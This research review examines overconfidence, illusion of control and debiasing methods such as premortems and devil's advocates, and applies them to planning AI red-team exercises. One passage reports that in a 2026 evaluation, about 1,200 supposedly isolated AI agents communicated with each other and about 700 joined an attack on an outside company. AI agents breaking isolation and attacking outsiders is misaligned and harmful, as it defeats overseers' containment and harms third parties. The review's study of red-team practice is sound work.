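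This was one very small experiment and the difference was only just significant, but it suggests that people are persuaded more by a specific alternative they can watch working than by a general reminder that they could be wrong. The head of safety could do something similar by recording, for each failed attack, whether the filter blocked it or the model would have refused anyway.

### People with real control can underrate it

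In most of these experiments, people had no control. Someone who should answer 0 on a scale from 0 to 100 can only err upwards, so even careless answers will look like an illusion of control. This doesn't explain why trained students gave lower ratings than untrained ones on the same scale, but it may make the illusion seem more general than it is.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also studied people who did have control. In one task, described in Collins's blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control*, clicking a mouse could change the colour of the screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it at 85%, and were accurate at 100%. Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that overestimation looked universal because earlier research concentrated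 on situations with little control.

Other researchers have questioned the data in several of Gino's papers. Gino's collaborators report who handled the data for their joint work on a website called Many Co-Authors, where Moore wrote that Gino had handled all the data files for this paper. Moore also reported that a direct replication of the second of its three studies had largely confirmed the original results. We therefore put reasonable weight on the main finding, and less on the details of the other two studies.

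If the finding is right, a head of safety with a very effective filter may already underrate it, and considering the opposite would then risk the overcorrection described earlier. Comparing results with the filter on and off doesn't have this bias, because it can show that the filter is either more or less effective than they thought.

Developers can also misjudge how well they control the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation using AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined an attack on an outside company.

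One failed assumption does not prove that the planners were biased. A perfectly calibrated planner who is 95% sure of each of 20 assumptions should expect one to fail. To show an illusion of control, researchers would need to know how confident the planners were in many assumptions and compare that confidence with how often the assumptions held.

### Would an outsider judge the plan better?

A company might prefer to have someone other than the plan's author judge it. *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers* (Koehler and Harvey, 1997) found that this can reduce or increase overconfidence, depending on the task.

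In each of their three experiments, "actors" produced answers or decisions and said how likely these were to be right. "Observers" then judged the same answers. A third group judged them only after giving their own answer, which makes this a simple test of considering an alternative.

The first two tasks tested knowledge. One was to identify countries from their outlines and a few statistics, and the other was to date historical events. In the third task, which was about control, actors prescribed drugs to imaginary patients to bring a "happiness index" into a narrow range, and saw the result after each attempt. The table shows the average confidence of each group.

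| Task | Success rate | Actors | Observers | Observers who first gave their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying countries | 32% | 38% | 50% | 52% |
| Dating events | 23% | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| Treating patients | 27% | 60% | 53% | 55% |

Actors were significantly less confident than observers about the countries, and significantly more confident about the treatments. The small difference on dates could have been due to chance. Koehler and Harvey think that actors who had to come up with a country still had the rejected possibilities in mind, while observers saw only the final answer. They are less sure why the difference reversed for the treatments. Actors had some real influence over the patients and received regular feedback, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so the experiment does not establish that a feeling of control caused the extra confidence.

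Red-team planning involves both kinds of judgement. Listing the ways someone could misuse a model is mostly a knowledge task, and an outsider who reads the finished list may be more impressed by it than the person who struggled to write it. Adjusting a filter until the attacks stop is more like treating the patients. An outsider might be less confident in that task than the head of safety, who, like a company founder, influences only part of the result. But the outsider could still be far too confident, as observers were when they gave the treatments a 53% chance of success, about twice the true rate.

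Giving an alternative first did not lower observers' confidence in any of the experiments, which is the most discouraging result for considering the opposite. One likely reason is that observers had already seen the actor's answer, so their alternatives were close to it, and a close alternative can seem to confirm the original answer. On the dating task, their alternatives were an average of 82 years from the actor's answer, compared with 167 years for another actor's independent guess.

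In an earlier study by Harvey and Ayton that used the same treatment task, observers had time to form their own view while the actor was deciding. They were 11 percentage points less confident than the actors, compared with seven here. Koehler and Harvey suggest testing whether the order matters by having some observers give their own answer before they see the actor's. Until somebody runs that test, a company that wants an outside opinion on its red-team plan would be sensible to ask the outsider which attacks they would try, and only then show them the plan.

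## How do red-teamers differ from founders?

Much of the field evidence on overconfidence comes from people who start companies, and it probably applies better to the person who commissions a red-team exercise than to the people who carry it out. A head of safety, like a founder, has a plan to defend and the power to change it, while a red-teamer's job is to find fault with something other people built. Red-teamers can still be biased, since professionals who attack computer networks also show confirmation bias. No study seems to have compared founders with heads of safety or red-teamers, so applying the founder findings to red-teaming requires some inference.

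### A year of founders' sales forecasts

In *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed about 1,000 Utah businesses for 13 months. The median business was seven years old and had two employees besides the founder. Each month, founders reported their revenue, forecast its growth over the next four weeks, and gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result.

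Founders in the control group overestimated their monthly growth by a median of five percentage points. Experience helped little, since the figure was still four points for businesses at least seven years old. The founders were also overprecise, which the researchers measured as

overprecision = (spread of actual growth − spread of the founder's range) / 2.65.

Each spread runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so dividing it by 2.65 gives an approximate standard deviation. For example, if a founder's monthly growth usually falls between −40% and +50%, but their range is only 0% to 20%, their overprecision is (90 − 20)/2.65, or about 26 points. The median in the study was 21 points.

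These founders learned every month whether they had been right, which is much better feedback than a head of safety gets. Misremembering their forecasts may be one reason they didn't learn more from it. When the researchers asked the control group how far off their last forecast had been, the median answer was zero.

The researchers therefore showed a second group their actual errors every month. This did not reduce overestimation, and there was only weak evidence that it reduced overprecision. Yang and colleagues think founders who could no longer forget their errors blamed them on outside events instead. Among founders who saw their errors, those who blamed outside events for a bad month when the typical firm in their industry had beaten its forecast also tended to overestimate more. There was no such link in the control group, but only about 3% of that group's answers met this strict definition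 of misplaced blame, so the explanation is tentative.

A third group of founders saw their errors and also answered a series of questions. They described a belief that went against conventional wisdom in their industry and explained why others did not share it. They then proposed two plans, listed what would have to be true for each to work, and said how they would test those conditions. They also did a short premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. A month later, the researchers asked whether they had run any of the tests.

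Several of these questions resemble considering the opposite. Access to them reduced one kind of overconfidence, overprecision, by 3.4 points, or about 15%, and this effect lasted. It also increased another kind, overestimation, by about 2.3 points a month, although that effect faded over the year. The researchers suggest that asking for an unconventional belief strengthened founders' faith in their own ideas, while listing conditions made them notice what they didn't know.

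### Did testing their ideas make founders less overconfident?

Yang and colleagues also measured engagement by how much founders typed. They estimated that greater engagement with testing, relative to theorising, reduced overestimation by 2.25 points per standard deviation but increased overprecision by 3.34 points.

There is a good reason to doubt this result. The researchers did not randomly assign some founders to do more testing. They only randomly assigned access to the whole set of questions, then used a method called instrumental variables, which in its simplest form is

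effect of engagement = effect of access / difference in engagement that access produced.

The measure of engagement with testing was the amount a founder typed about tests minus the amount they typed about theory. Founders in the control group typed nothing about either, so they scored zero. Founders with access answered five questions about theory and one about testing, so their average score was presumably negative. Dividing the effect of access by a negative difference in scores reverses its sign. If the difference was −1.02 standard deviations, the access effects of +2.32 and −3.4 become −2.27 and +3.33, which almost exactly match the reported effects of testing.

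The apparent benefit of testing may therefore be the harmful effect of access with its sign reversed. The study has a similar problem with the premortem. It found no separate effect, but everyone who did the premortem also answered the other questions, so the experiment could not isolate the premortem's effect.

### Who decides to start a business?

Overconfidence may also influence who becomes a founder. *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) cites interviews with nearly 3,000 founders, 81% of whom put their chance of success at 70% or higher. A third said they were certain to succeed. Only about half of new American businesses survive five years.

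Cain and colleagues tested which kind of overconfidence leads people to enter a competition. In their first experiment, 160 people took an easy quiz and a difficult one, then chose one to compete on for a cash prize. Their chance of winning rose with their rank among the people who chose the same quiz.

| | Easy quiz | Difficult quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Average guess of own score | 5.9 | 4.6 |
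| Average overplacement, in points | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| People who chose to compete on it | 107 | 53 |
| Average expected winnings | $2.52 | $5.09 |

Two-thirds of participants chose the easy quiz, where they underestimated their own scores but thought they had done better than others. This choice was a mistake for 74 of those 107 people, who would have had higher expected winnings on the difficult quiz. Cain and colleagues concluded from two experiments and a comparison of real industries that people enter a market because of overplacement. Overestimation had either no relationship with entry or a negative one.

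Vörös (2020), in *Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation*, argues that this may not describe real founders. A market can look easy to enter even though running a business in it is hard, and people tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks. Participants in some earlier experiments had also received feedback about their competitors, which may have prompted them to make comparisons. Vörös concluded from an international survey of entrepreneurship that new founders' overconfidence comes from focusing on themselves, and that they were too sure of beliefs that supported their decision to start a business. However, a survey can't easily show whether people held these beliefs before they became founders or adopted them afterwards to justify the choice.

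This disagreement affects what to expect from the leaders of AI companies. Moore and Healy predict that people facing a hard task will doubt they are better at it than others, but this prediction applies to people who did not choose the task. Cain and colleagues argue that those who volunteer for a difficult competition are often the minority who think they are better than everyone else. Someone who founds an AI company because they expect to build the technology more safely than their rivals would fit this description, but a head of safety who joined later might not.

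### Training founders to doubt their ideas

Longer training has affected founders' decisions more clearly than the Utah questions did. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials involving 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. Some founders learned to treat a business idea as a theory, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously.

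Trained founders were more likely to abandon their ideas, and more likely to make one or two radical changes to their business model rather than none or many. The researchers attribute the abandoned ideas to "methodic doubt", meaning that founders became more aware of circumstances in which their idea would fail. This is close to what considering the opposite is meant to achieve. But the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the training taught several other skills, so the trials don't show that doubt alone led founders to abandon their ideas.

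Abandoning more ideas helps only if the ideas are bad. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, examined this with 382 founders from two trials in Milan and Turin. Every founder attended eight three-hour sessions on developing a start-up, but only half learned the scientific approach. The researchers repeatedly asked founders how valuable they thought their projects were and how likely they were to abandon them.

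Trained founders who gave up had first lowered their estimates of the project's value, and had done so earlier than untrained founders. Coali and colleagues tested whether the training had made founders too critical, which would have led them to abandon better projects than untrained founders did. The trained founders' abandoned projects were not significantly more likely to have attracted outside funding, and experts did not rate them significantly higher.

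The results about five years later also suggest that the training did not simply make founders pessimistic. By then, trained founders had abandoned fewer projects than untrained ones, come up with more new ideas, and launched companies from more of their projects.

The results from training founders are some of the best evidence that people can learn to question a plan they care about and make better decisions as a result. They don't directly measure calibration, because nobody knows what an early business idea is really worth. The founders also had 24 hours of training and could test their ideas by talking to customers, while a head of safety who spends ten minutes writing down contrary reasons gets neither that practice nor any new evidence.

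### A short prompt that worked equally well for founders and others

A head of safety who is short of time may reuse the plan used for the previous model. This would be status-quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are even when there is a better option. *Breaking the Status-Quo* (Bastian, Fredriks and Englis, 2026) tested whether a short exercise could reduce this bias.

The study recruited American adults online and analysed the answers of 283, of whom 133 had started a business. One group read about status-quo bias and then reflected on past decisions in which they had repeated an earlier choice without properly considering alternatives. Another group reflected first and then read. The control group described drawings of everyday scenes. Everyone then made three business decisions, each with an option that continued the existing arrangement.

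Out of three decisions, the control group chose the status quo an average of 0.90 times (30%). The average was 0.56 (about 19%) for people who learned about the bias first and 0.70 (about 23%) for people who reflected first.

The evidence for the group that reflected first is weaker. Bastian and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and that group's result (p = 0.047) would not be significant in a two-sided test. The difference between the two orders was not significant either.

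People who had started a business were no more biased than the others, and the exercise did not work significantly better or worse for them. But each group had only about 44 of them on average, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. They also may not have been running a company at the time.

The study did not test overconfidence or considering the opposite. Choosing the status quo less often is also not always an improvement. People who have just read that they stick with existing arrangements too often may choose something new because they think they should. Dropping last year's plan would help a head of safety only if the new plan was better.

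### When more evidence makes people harder to persuade

Simon and Kim (2017), in *Two sources of overconfidence*, studied whether the source of people's overconfidence matters. They had 163 business students play a founder deciding whether to launch an internet marketing product. The students answered up to three factual questions relevant to the decision, such as how many people had started using the internet in the previous year, and said how sure they were.

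The researchers kept only the wrong answers. For each question, they separated the students who were immediately very sure from those who were only mildly sure. The mildly sure students studied accurate but misleading evidence, such as figures on the growth of internet use in China. This made many of them much more confident. The researchers paired students from the two groups who were now equally confident, and told both that a knowledgeable friend thought they were wrong.

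Students who had studied the evidence were much less likely to switch to the right answer than those who were immediately confident, with odds about 93% lower in the researchers' statistical model. For instance, if half of the immediately confident students had switched, only about 6% of those who had studied the evidence would have. They also reduced their confidence by an estimated 28 points less.

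The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random. People who start out unsure may differ in other ways from people who are sure at once, although the groups were similar in optimism and experience. Students may also have had good reason to resist the friend's opinion, since they had just seen figures that seemed to contradict it. Still, the result suggests that someone who spends weeks collecting evidence that a safeguard works may be as confident as a colleague with a hunch but much harder to persuade when a tester disagrees.

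Simon and Kim did not ask students to consider the opposite, so we don't know whether doing so would have made the students more willing to change their minds. Their result still suggests asking planners for contrary reasons early, before they have built a detailed case.

### How the jobs differ

The table compares a typical founder, a head of safety who commissions an exercise, and a red-teamer who carries it out. It describes their jobs and is not based on measurements of the people who do them.

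| | Founder | Head of safety | Red-teamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chose to start a business despite the risk of failure | Chose to join a company that builds frontier models | Usually has specialist knowledge or skill at finding flaws |
| Assigned role | Make the business succeed | Make the model safe enough to release | Make the safeguards fail |
| Pay and reputation | Benefits if the business grows | Benefits from a safe release, and often from a prompt one | Benefits from impressive findings and repeat work |
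| Power over scope | Decides what to sell and which ideas to test | Decides which harms, attackers and results count | Usually works within somebody else's brief |
| Feedback | Sees sales every month | Sees test results but only some later misuse | Sees the flaws they find but rarely the ones they miss |

The assigned role probably makes the biggest difference. The head of safety has little reason to look for problems with a clean result, which is good news for them, while a red-teamer may be disappointed by it and so has a reason to keep looking. But a red-teamer might exaggerate how serious a finding is, or keep eliciting an easy kind of harm, as some of Anthropic's crowd workers did. A contractor who wants to work for the company again might hesitate to say that the exercise was badly designed. These effects of the incentives are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them in AI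 red-teaming.

Paying people for accuracy might help. In Utah, a $5 bonus for accurate forecasts did not noticeably change how well the reminders or questions worked. But Yang and colleagues describe another experiment in which rewards of up to $400 made founders' forecasts less biased. A company could offer a red-teamer a similar reward for correctly predicting whether another team will find a new flaw. Rewarding correct estimates of how many flaws everyone has missed would be much harder, because nobody knows the answer.

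Red-teamers also get one-sided feedback. Suppose a model has ten serious weaknesses and a red-teamer finds four. The final report will describe only those four, so the exercise may look like a success to the red-teamer. Complete feedback did not make the Utah founders well calibrated, so there is even less reason to expect experience alone to teach red-teamers how much they miss.

Only someone with power over the scope of an exercise can act on a doubt about it. One of the six biologists in the earlier example might realise that a real attacker would have a year rather than two weeks, but only the head of safety can extend the exercise. Asking the biologists for contrary reasons would therefore help little unless somebody has to respond to those reasons. The company also cannot assume that the biologists will judge the plan more soberly because they did not write it, since in the experiments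 on actors and observers, outsiders were sometimes more confident.

### Professional red-teamers are biased too

The best direct evidence on red-teamers comes from cybersecurity, where professionals try to break into computer networks. Gutzwiller, Ferguson-Walter and Fugate (2019), in *Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?*, looked for biases in data from an earlier experiment. They found signs of anchoring and of the sunk cost fallacy, persisting with something because of the effort already put into it. Some red-teamers also seemed to base decisions on a single piece of information they considered most useful.

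In 2024 Gutzwiller and colleagues published a larger analysis of 139 professional red-teamers in a two-day experiment. They found extensive evidence of confirmation bias and of framing effects, in which people's decisions depend on how a situation is presented. For example, an attacker with confirmation bias might decide that a particular computer holds the valuable data and explain away signs that it doesn't. Professionals who are paid to look for other people's mistakes evidently still favour their own theories.

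These analyses were exploratory. Researchers who look for many biases in existing data are likely to find some patterns by chance, and the work did not show that red-teamers are more or less biased than other people. Newer experiments are better suited to measuring particular biases. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes a network in which researchers planted triggers meant to elicit five biases, including confirmation bias and the sunk cost fallacy. The aim is to help defenders exploit attackers' biases, for instance by keeping them on an unproductive path, rather than to help attackers overcome those biases.

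A tester who breaks into networks and one who questions an AI model about biology do different work, but both choose a line of attack, receive ambiguous responses and have to decide whether to continue. A biologist who has spent a week on one way of disguising a request could easily persist for the same reasons as a network attacker. The biologist's attempts would then be less independent, so failing to get a harmful answer would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

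The cybersecurity studies looked at how red-teamers attack. They did not establish whether red-teamers overestimate how thorough they have been, which matters more for interpreting a result that found no problems. They also did not test whether considering the opposite would help.

### Which findings carry over, and to whom?

Overestimation can survive years of feedback, and of the findings about founders, this one applies most convincingly to red-teamers. If founders who see their sales every month remain too optimistic, a head of safety who rarely learns about missed dangers could easily do the same. This is an inference, but it is stronger because the head of safety gets less feedback. The size of the founders' error does not apply to red-teamers, because sales forecasts and judgements about safeguards have no common scale.

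Showing founders their past mistakes did not correct their overconfidence, but it is less certain that this would fail with a head of safety. A head of safety might blame an earlier failure on an unusually skilled attacker, just as a founder might blame a bad month on the economy. But a red-team failure often leaves a record of the exact prompts that got through, which could make it harder to explain away than a fall in sales. A company could reasonably keep such records without relying on them to correct overconfidence.

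The start-up training is a better model for the head of safety than for the red-teamers, because it taught people to decide whether to continue with their own plan. The equivalent for a red-team plan would be to list what must be true for a clean result to be reassuring, then test the most doubtful condition. For example, if the plan assumes that two weeks is long enough, the company could give one biologist two months. No trial has tested this with people who plan red-team exercises. The Utah results suggest that listing conditions without testing them may make planners less sure of their estimates but no less optimistic.

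The findings on market entry apply mainly to company leaders, and only if choosing to build frontier AI is like choosing to enter a competition. A leader who overrates the company relative to its rivals might accept that its safeguards have flaws and still believe they are the best available. Asking how the safeguards could fail would not address that belief. A more relevant question would be what a rival tests for that the company does not, if the leader could find out.

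The network studies are a better guide for red-teamers than anything known about founders. They suggest that red-teamers should consider the opposite of a different judgement. The head of safety needs to ask why a clean result might be wrong, but a biologist in the middle of an exercise needs to ask why the current line of attack might be the wrong one and what a different attacker would try.

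## What happened when risk experts and project teams were debiased?

Short training sessions seem to have made national risk analysts less biased on a questionnaire and software developers more willing to criticise their own ideas. Whether debiasing leads professionals to better decisions is much less clear, because few researchers have measured this. The most encouraging result is that premortems helped teams of managers and engineers find more of the serious risks in a plan. A more elaborate method that intelligence agencies teach did not make analysts more accurate. None of these trials involved people who red-team AI models.

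### National risk analysts

The experts who write a national risk assessment do a job rather like our head of safety's. They decide which threats matter most, from floods to wars, and estimate how likely and how damaging each one is. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied 71 of these analysts, more than half of those in one European country, and 118 master's students in risk-related programmes. Of these, 56 analysts and 116 students gave usable answers.

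Everyone filled in a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, and worked in a group on the racing case modelled on the Challenger launch. They then filled in a second questionnaire with similar questions. The training took about 40 minutes.

The questions on confirmation bias asked people how they would test a belief, such as one about what caused an outcome. A head of safety with this bias might believe the attacks failed because of a new filter and never repeat them with the filter off.

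The training reduced biased answers about as much among analysts as among students. The analysts were less biased than the students throughout, even on questions that had nothing to do with national risk, which the researchers had not expected. Age, education and previous knowledge of biases did not explain the difference. After the training, the analysts still showed confirmation bias on more than a third of the questions.

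The study had no untreated comparison group, so we can't be sure that the training caused the improvement. Participants may have done better on the second questionnaire just because they had practiced on the first. Half of them received the questionnaires in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the two can't explain the result. The training included both a lecture and a group case, and the study can't separate their effects. It also did not test considering the opposite by itself.

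The researchers did not measure confidence or forecast accuracy. They ran the experiment at the conference that concluded the national risk assessment, so the training came too late to improve the analysts' work on it.

Participants also rated how biased they were compared with the average person. Both groups thought they were less biased than average, before and after the training, and these ratings were almost unrelated to how biased their answers were. A head of safety's feeling of being objective is therefore weak evidence that they don't need a debiasing exercise.

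### Software developers and their own designs

In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025) studied people in a position similar to that of a head of safety who has to question their own plan. The main experiment had eight pairs of software practitioners and eight pairs of students, and the two members of each pair had worked on the same software system. One randomly chosen member of each pair attended an hour-long workshop while the other took a break. Each then spent up to 30 minutes alone with a researcher, thinking aloud about how to improve the system's design.

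The workshop taught people to list several solutions to a problem and to name at least one drawback and one risk of each, which is close to considering the opposite. Another researcher then classified what people said, without knowing who had attended.

| Average per person | Took a break | Attended the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for a solution | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| Arguments against a solution | 3.3 | 7.3 |
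| Signs of anchoring | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Signs of optimism bias | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Signs of confirmation bias | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Share of arguments that were biased | 50% | 23% |

The clearest results were the increase in arguments against a solution (p = 0.002) and the fall in the share of biased arguments (p < 0.001). The drop in confirmation bias could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.21). The researchers tested only for differences in the direction they predicted. The drops in anchoring and optimism bias were only just significant in these tests and would not have been significant in two-sided tests.

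The measure may also overstate the workshop's effect. An argument counted as biased if, for example, someone recommended a technology without giving a reason or mentioning an alternative. People who have just spent an hour learning to list alternatives and drawbacks will probably make fewer such arguments even if their designs are no better, and nobody rated the designs. The comparison group only took a break, so any workshop might have had some of the same effect.

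Borowa and colleagues conclude that practitioners were more biased than students, perhaps because they were attached to systems they had spent years on. However, this conclusion is based on the number of biased statements, and practitioners talked more. Among people who took a break, practitioners made nearly three times as many arguments as students, but about half of each group's arguments were biased. After the workshop, the share was lower in both groups, at just under 30% for practitioners and 18% for students. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that experienced people are more biased or easier to debias.

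### Is there a trial with AI red-teamers?

No published trial appears to have tested considering the opposite, or any similar technique, with people who red-team or evaluate AI models. A company could have run one privately. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites a review which found that non-disclosure agreements generally keep red-teaming practices hidden.

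Their own study comes closest in subject matter, because teams had to think of ways an AI product could cause harm. But it tested whether an AI assistant helps with this task, and involved no attempt to debias anyone.

In ten workshops, 54 people worked in teams on either a chatbot that offers emotional support or a medical system that helps allocate donated kidneys. Half of the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, related incidents or help grouping their ideas. Some teams brainstormed freely, while others used one of two structured methods. In the "futures wheel", people repeatedly ask what would happen next if the product became common, and in "empathy mapping", they imagine what a particular person affected by it would see, think and feel. People who worked in law or AI engineering then rated the ideas.

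| Ideas produced | With the AI tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 |
| Kidney system: benefits | 33 | 27 |
| Kidney system: risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney system: ways to reduce risks | 59 | 29 |

Teams with the tool found 20% more risks for the chatbot. Raters judged those risks slightly more plausible (3.9 compared with 3.6 on a five-point scale) and more severe (3.6 compared with 3.3), but no more original. For the kidney system, the risks were more specific to the product but otherwise no better. The tool did more to help people think of benefits, which would be less useful than risks for red-teaming. The number of benefits more than doubled for the chatbot.

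The tool also raised teams' confidence, whereas a debiasing exercise aims to lower it. Chatbot teams that used it ended up more confident that they could carry out a risk assessment (3.8 compared with 3.0 out of 5) and felt they would have more control over the product (2.9 compared with 2.0). Govers and colleagues treat this as a benefit, and it may be one if these teams understood the risks better. It could also be an illusion of control, since putting a possible solution on a whiteboard doesn't make the chatbot safer. The researchers didn't measure how well any team would have managed the risks, so we can't tell from this study which is true.

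We put little weight on any of these differences, because each of the ten combinations of product, method and assistance was tested in only one workshop, with one team. One unusually talkative or knowledgeable team could have changed the results a lot. The same caution applies to the finding most relevant to framing, that the structured methods did clearly better than free brainstorming.

### Imagining that the plan has already failed

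In a premortem, the leader tells the team that the plan has failed, and each person writes down why. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* contrasts this with an ordinary critique, in which people say what might go wrong. For example, the head of safety could tell colleagues that the red-team exercise found nothing, the company released the model, and six months later somebody used it to make a biological weapon.

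In *The premortem*, Collins describes three experiments and says the research on premortems is thin. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people thought of about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had definitely happened than when they imagined it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good, but Collins points out that Klein cites this experiment as showing that people become better at identifying reasons *correctly*.

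The second experiment, by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), measured 178 students' confidence in a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has definitely failed, lowered confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. Listing cons is very similar to considering the opposite, so a premortem may be a stronger version of the same exercise. However, lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group when the students went on to propose solutions. A head of safety could similarly regain confidence in a plan by thinking of fixes that nobody has tested.

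Gallop and Bischoff (2016) examined the quality of the risks people found, and their study provides the strongest evidence in this section that a debiasing technique can improve a plan. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

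Premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. Because the plan came from a real project, the researchers could also check whether teams found the rare, serious problems that the original planners had missed, and premortem teams did better at this too. This is very close to what we want from a red-team planner, but the study used one scenario with roughly 20 teams, and it compared premortems with brainstorming rather than with listing contrary reasons.

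Teams that identify risks don't always act on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) had ten teams run premortems early in a year-long project. The teams listed an average of about 18 reasons their game might fail and 17 ways to prevent failure. A common worry was that the game was too complex, but few teams simplified their plans. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether teams would have changed their plans even less without the premortem.

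Practitioners seem to like premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 of them from nearly eight years of work at a nuclear site and recommended the method as a good way to find risks. The review is evidence that busy organisations will keep using premortems, but it isn't a controlled trial.

### Devil's advocates and people who really disagree

A company could also ask someone to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if that person believes the argument. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the set-up. Participants considered a case in which they favoured low compensation, and saw that two other people agreed with them. Some also saw a third person argue for high compensation. These participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter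 had asked the person to take that side, but the arguments were the same in both cases.

The abstract of *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, reports that people who faced a sincere dissenter had a greater proportion of original thoughts, considered the opposite position more and changed their attitudes more. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their original view. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending.

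That experiment measured thoughts and attitudes. A follow-up by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of people's solutions, and sincere dissent again did better than a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement within a group also did more than a devil's advocate to stop people seeking only evidence that supported their view, partly through its effect on their confidence.

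A devil's advocate may still help when people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. The tendency to keep investing in a losing option was weaker in groups that had a devil's advocate and whose members had started with different preferences.

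These results are a little discouraging for considering the opposite, because a head of safety who writes reasons against their own plan is essentially playing devil's advocate. They might do better to find a biologist who really thinks the plan is weak. This would fit Herzog and Hertwig's finding that another person's estimate improves accuracy more than a second estimate of one's own.

On the other hand, challenges can be useful even when nobody sincerely believes them. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, had 45 design students plan a website where residents report problems such as potholes. Before revising their plans, some students simply reflected on their work, some followed written prompts about conflicts between the people the site would affect, and some read objections from an AI agent that took those people's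 side.

Students who used the prompts or the agent reported reconsidering more than those who only reflected, and they added more to their existing ideas. The study counted these additions as improvements, but that doesn't establish that the final plans were better. The results suggest that specific objections lead to more revision than a general invitation to reflect. The written prompts also seem to have reduced the number of new ideas, while students who used the agent both generated and discarded more ideas.

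### Comparing several explanations at once

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts draw a table with every possible explanation along the top and every piece of evidence down the side. They mark how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation and remove evidence that doesn't help tell the explanations apart. They are then supposed to choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour.

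That last rule can give odd results. Suppose the biologists fail, and the head of safety compares two explanations: strong safeguards and weak testers. Four pieces of evidence strongly support the first explanation, and one counts heavily against it. Nothing supports the second, and one piece counts slightly against it. The method favours the second explanation because the evidence against it is weaker.

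Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half received a half-day of training and then used the technique, and the other half worked however they liked. Their task was to decide which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, based on 12 facts about him and statistics about each tribe. By Bayes' theorem,

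probability of a tribe ∝ its share of the population × probability of the 12 facts for a member of that tribe,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the facts are independent of one another within each tribe, the correct answers are as follows.

| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability given the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

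The last column divided by the one before it measures how well the facts fit each tribe. They fit the Acanda (1.6) about as well as the Conda (1.5), so the main reason to choose the Conda is that there are six times as many of them. An analyst who ignores the population shares could easily choose the wrong tribe. Only 12% of the trained analysts used those shares, compared with 52% of the others, probably because the technique does not mention them.

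The training improved some parts of the analysts' work. Trained analysts were more likely than untrained analysts to consider which facts helped to distinguish the tribes (80% compared with 32%) and to check how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions (60% compared with 4%). But their answers were no more accurate. Of the trained analysts, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of untrained analysts, and guessing would have produced 25%. Trained analysts were also less consistent, as 36% of them reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. Every untrained analyst whose working the researchers could check reached a conclusion that followed from their working.

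Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the technique's rule of relying solely on contrary evidence. Most weighed evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider more sensible. The experiment therefore tests the technique as analysts actually use it. The task was much tidier than real intelligence work, but the researchers see no reason to expect the technique to do better on messier problems.

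Dhami and colleagues recommend that agencies look at better-supported alternatives, including considering the opposite. They cite 1984 work by Lord and colleagues and a 2007 study by Williams and Mandel, in which people judged probabilities more accurately when the question spelled out the alternative.

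## Does it work when AI models do the red-teaming?

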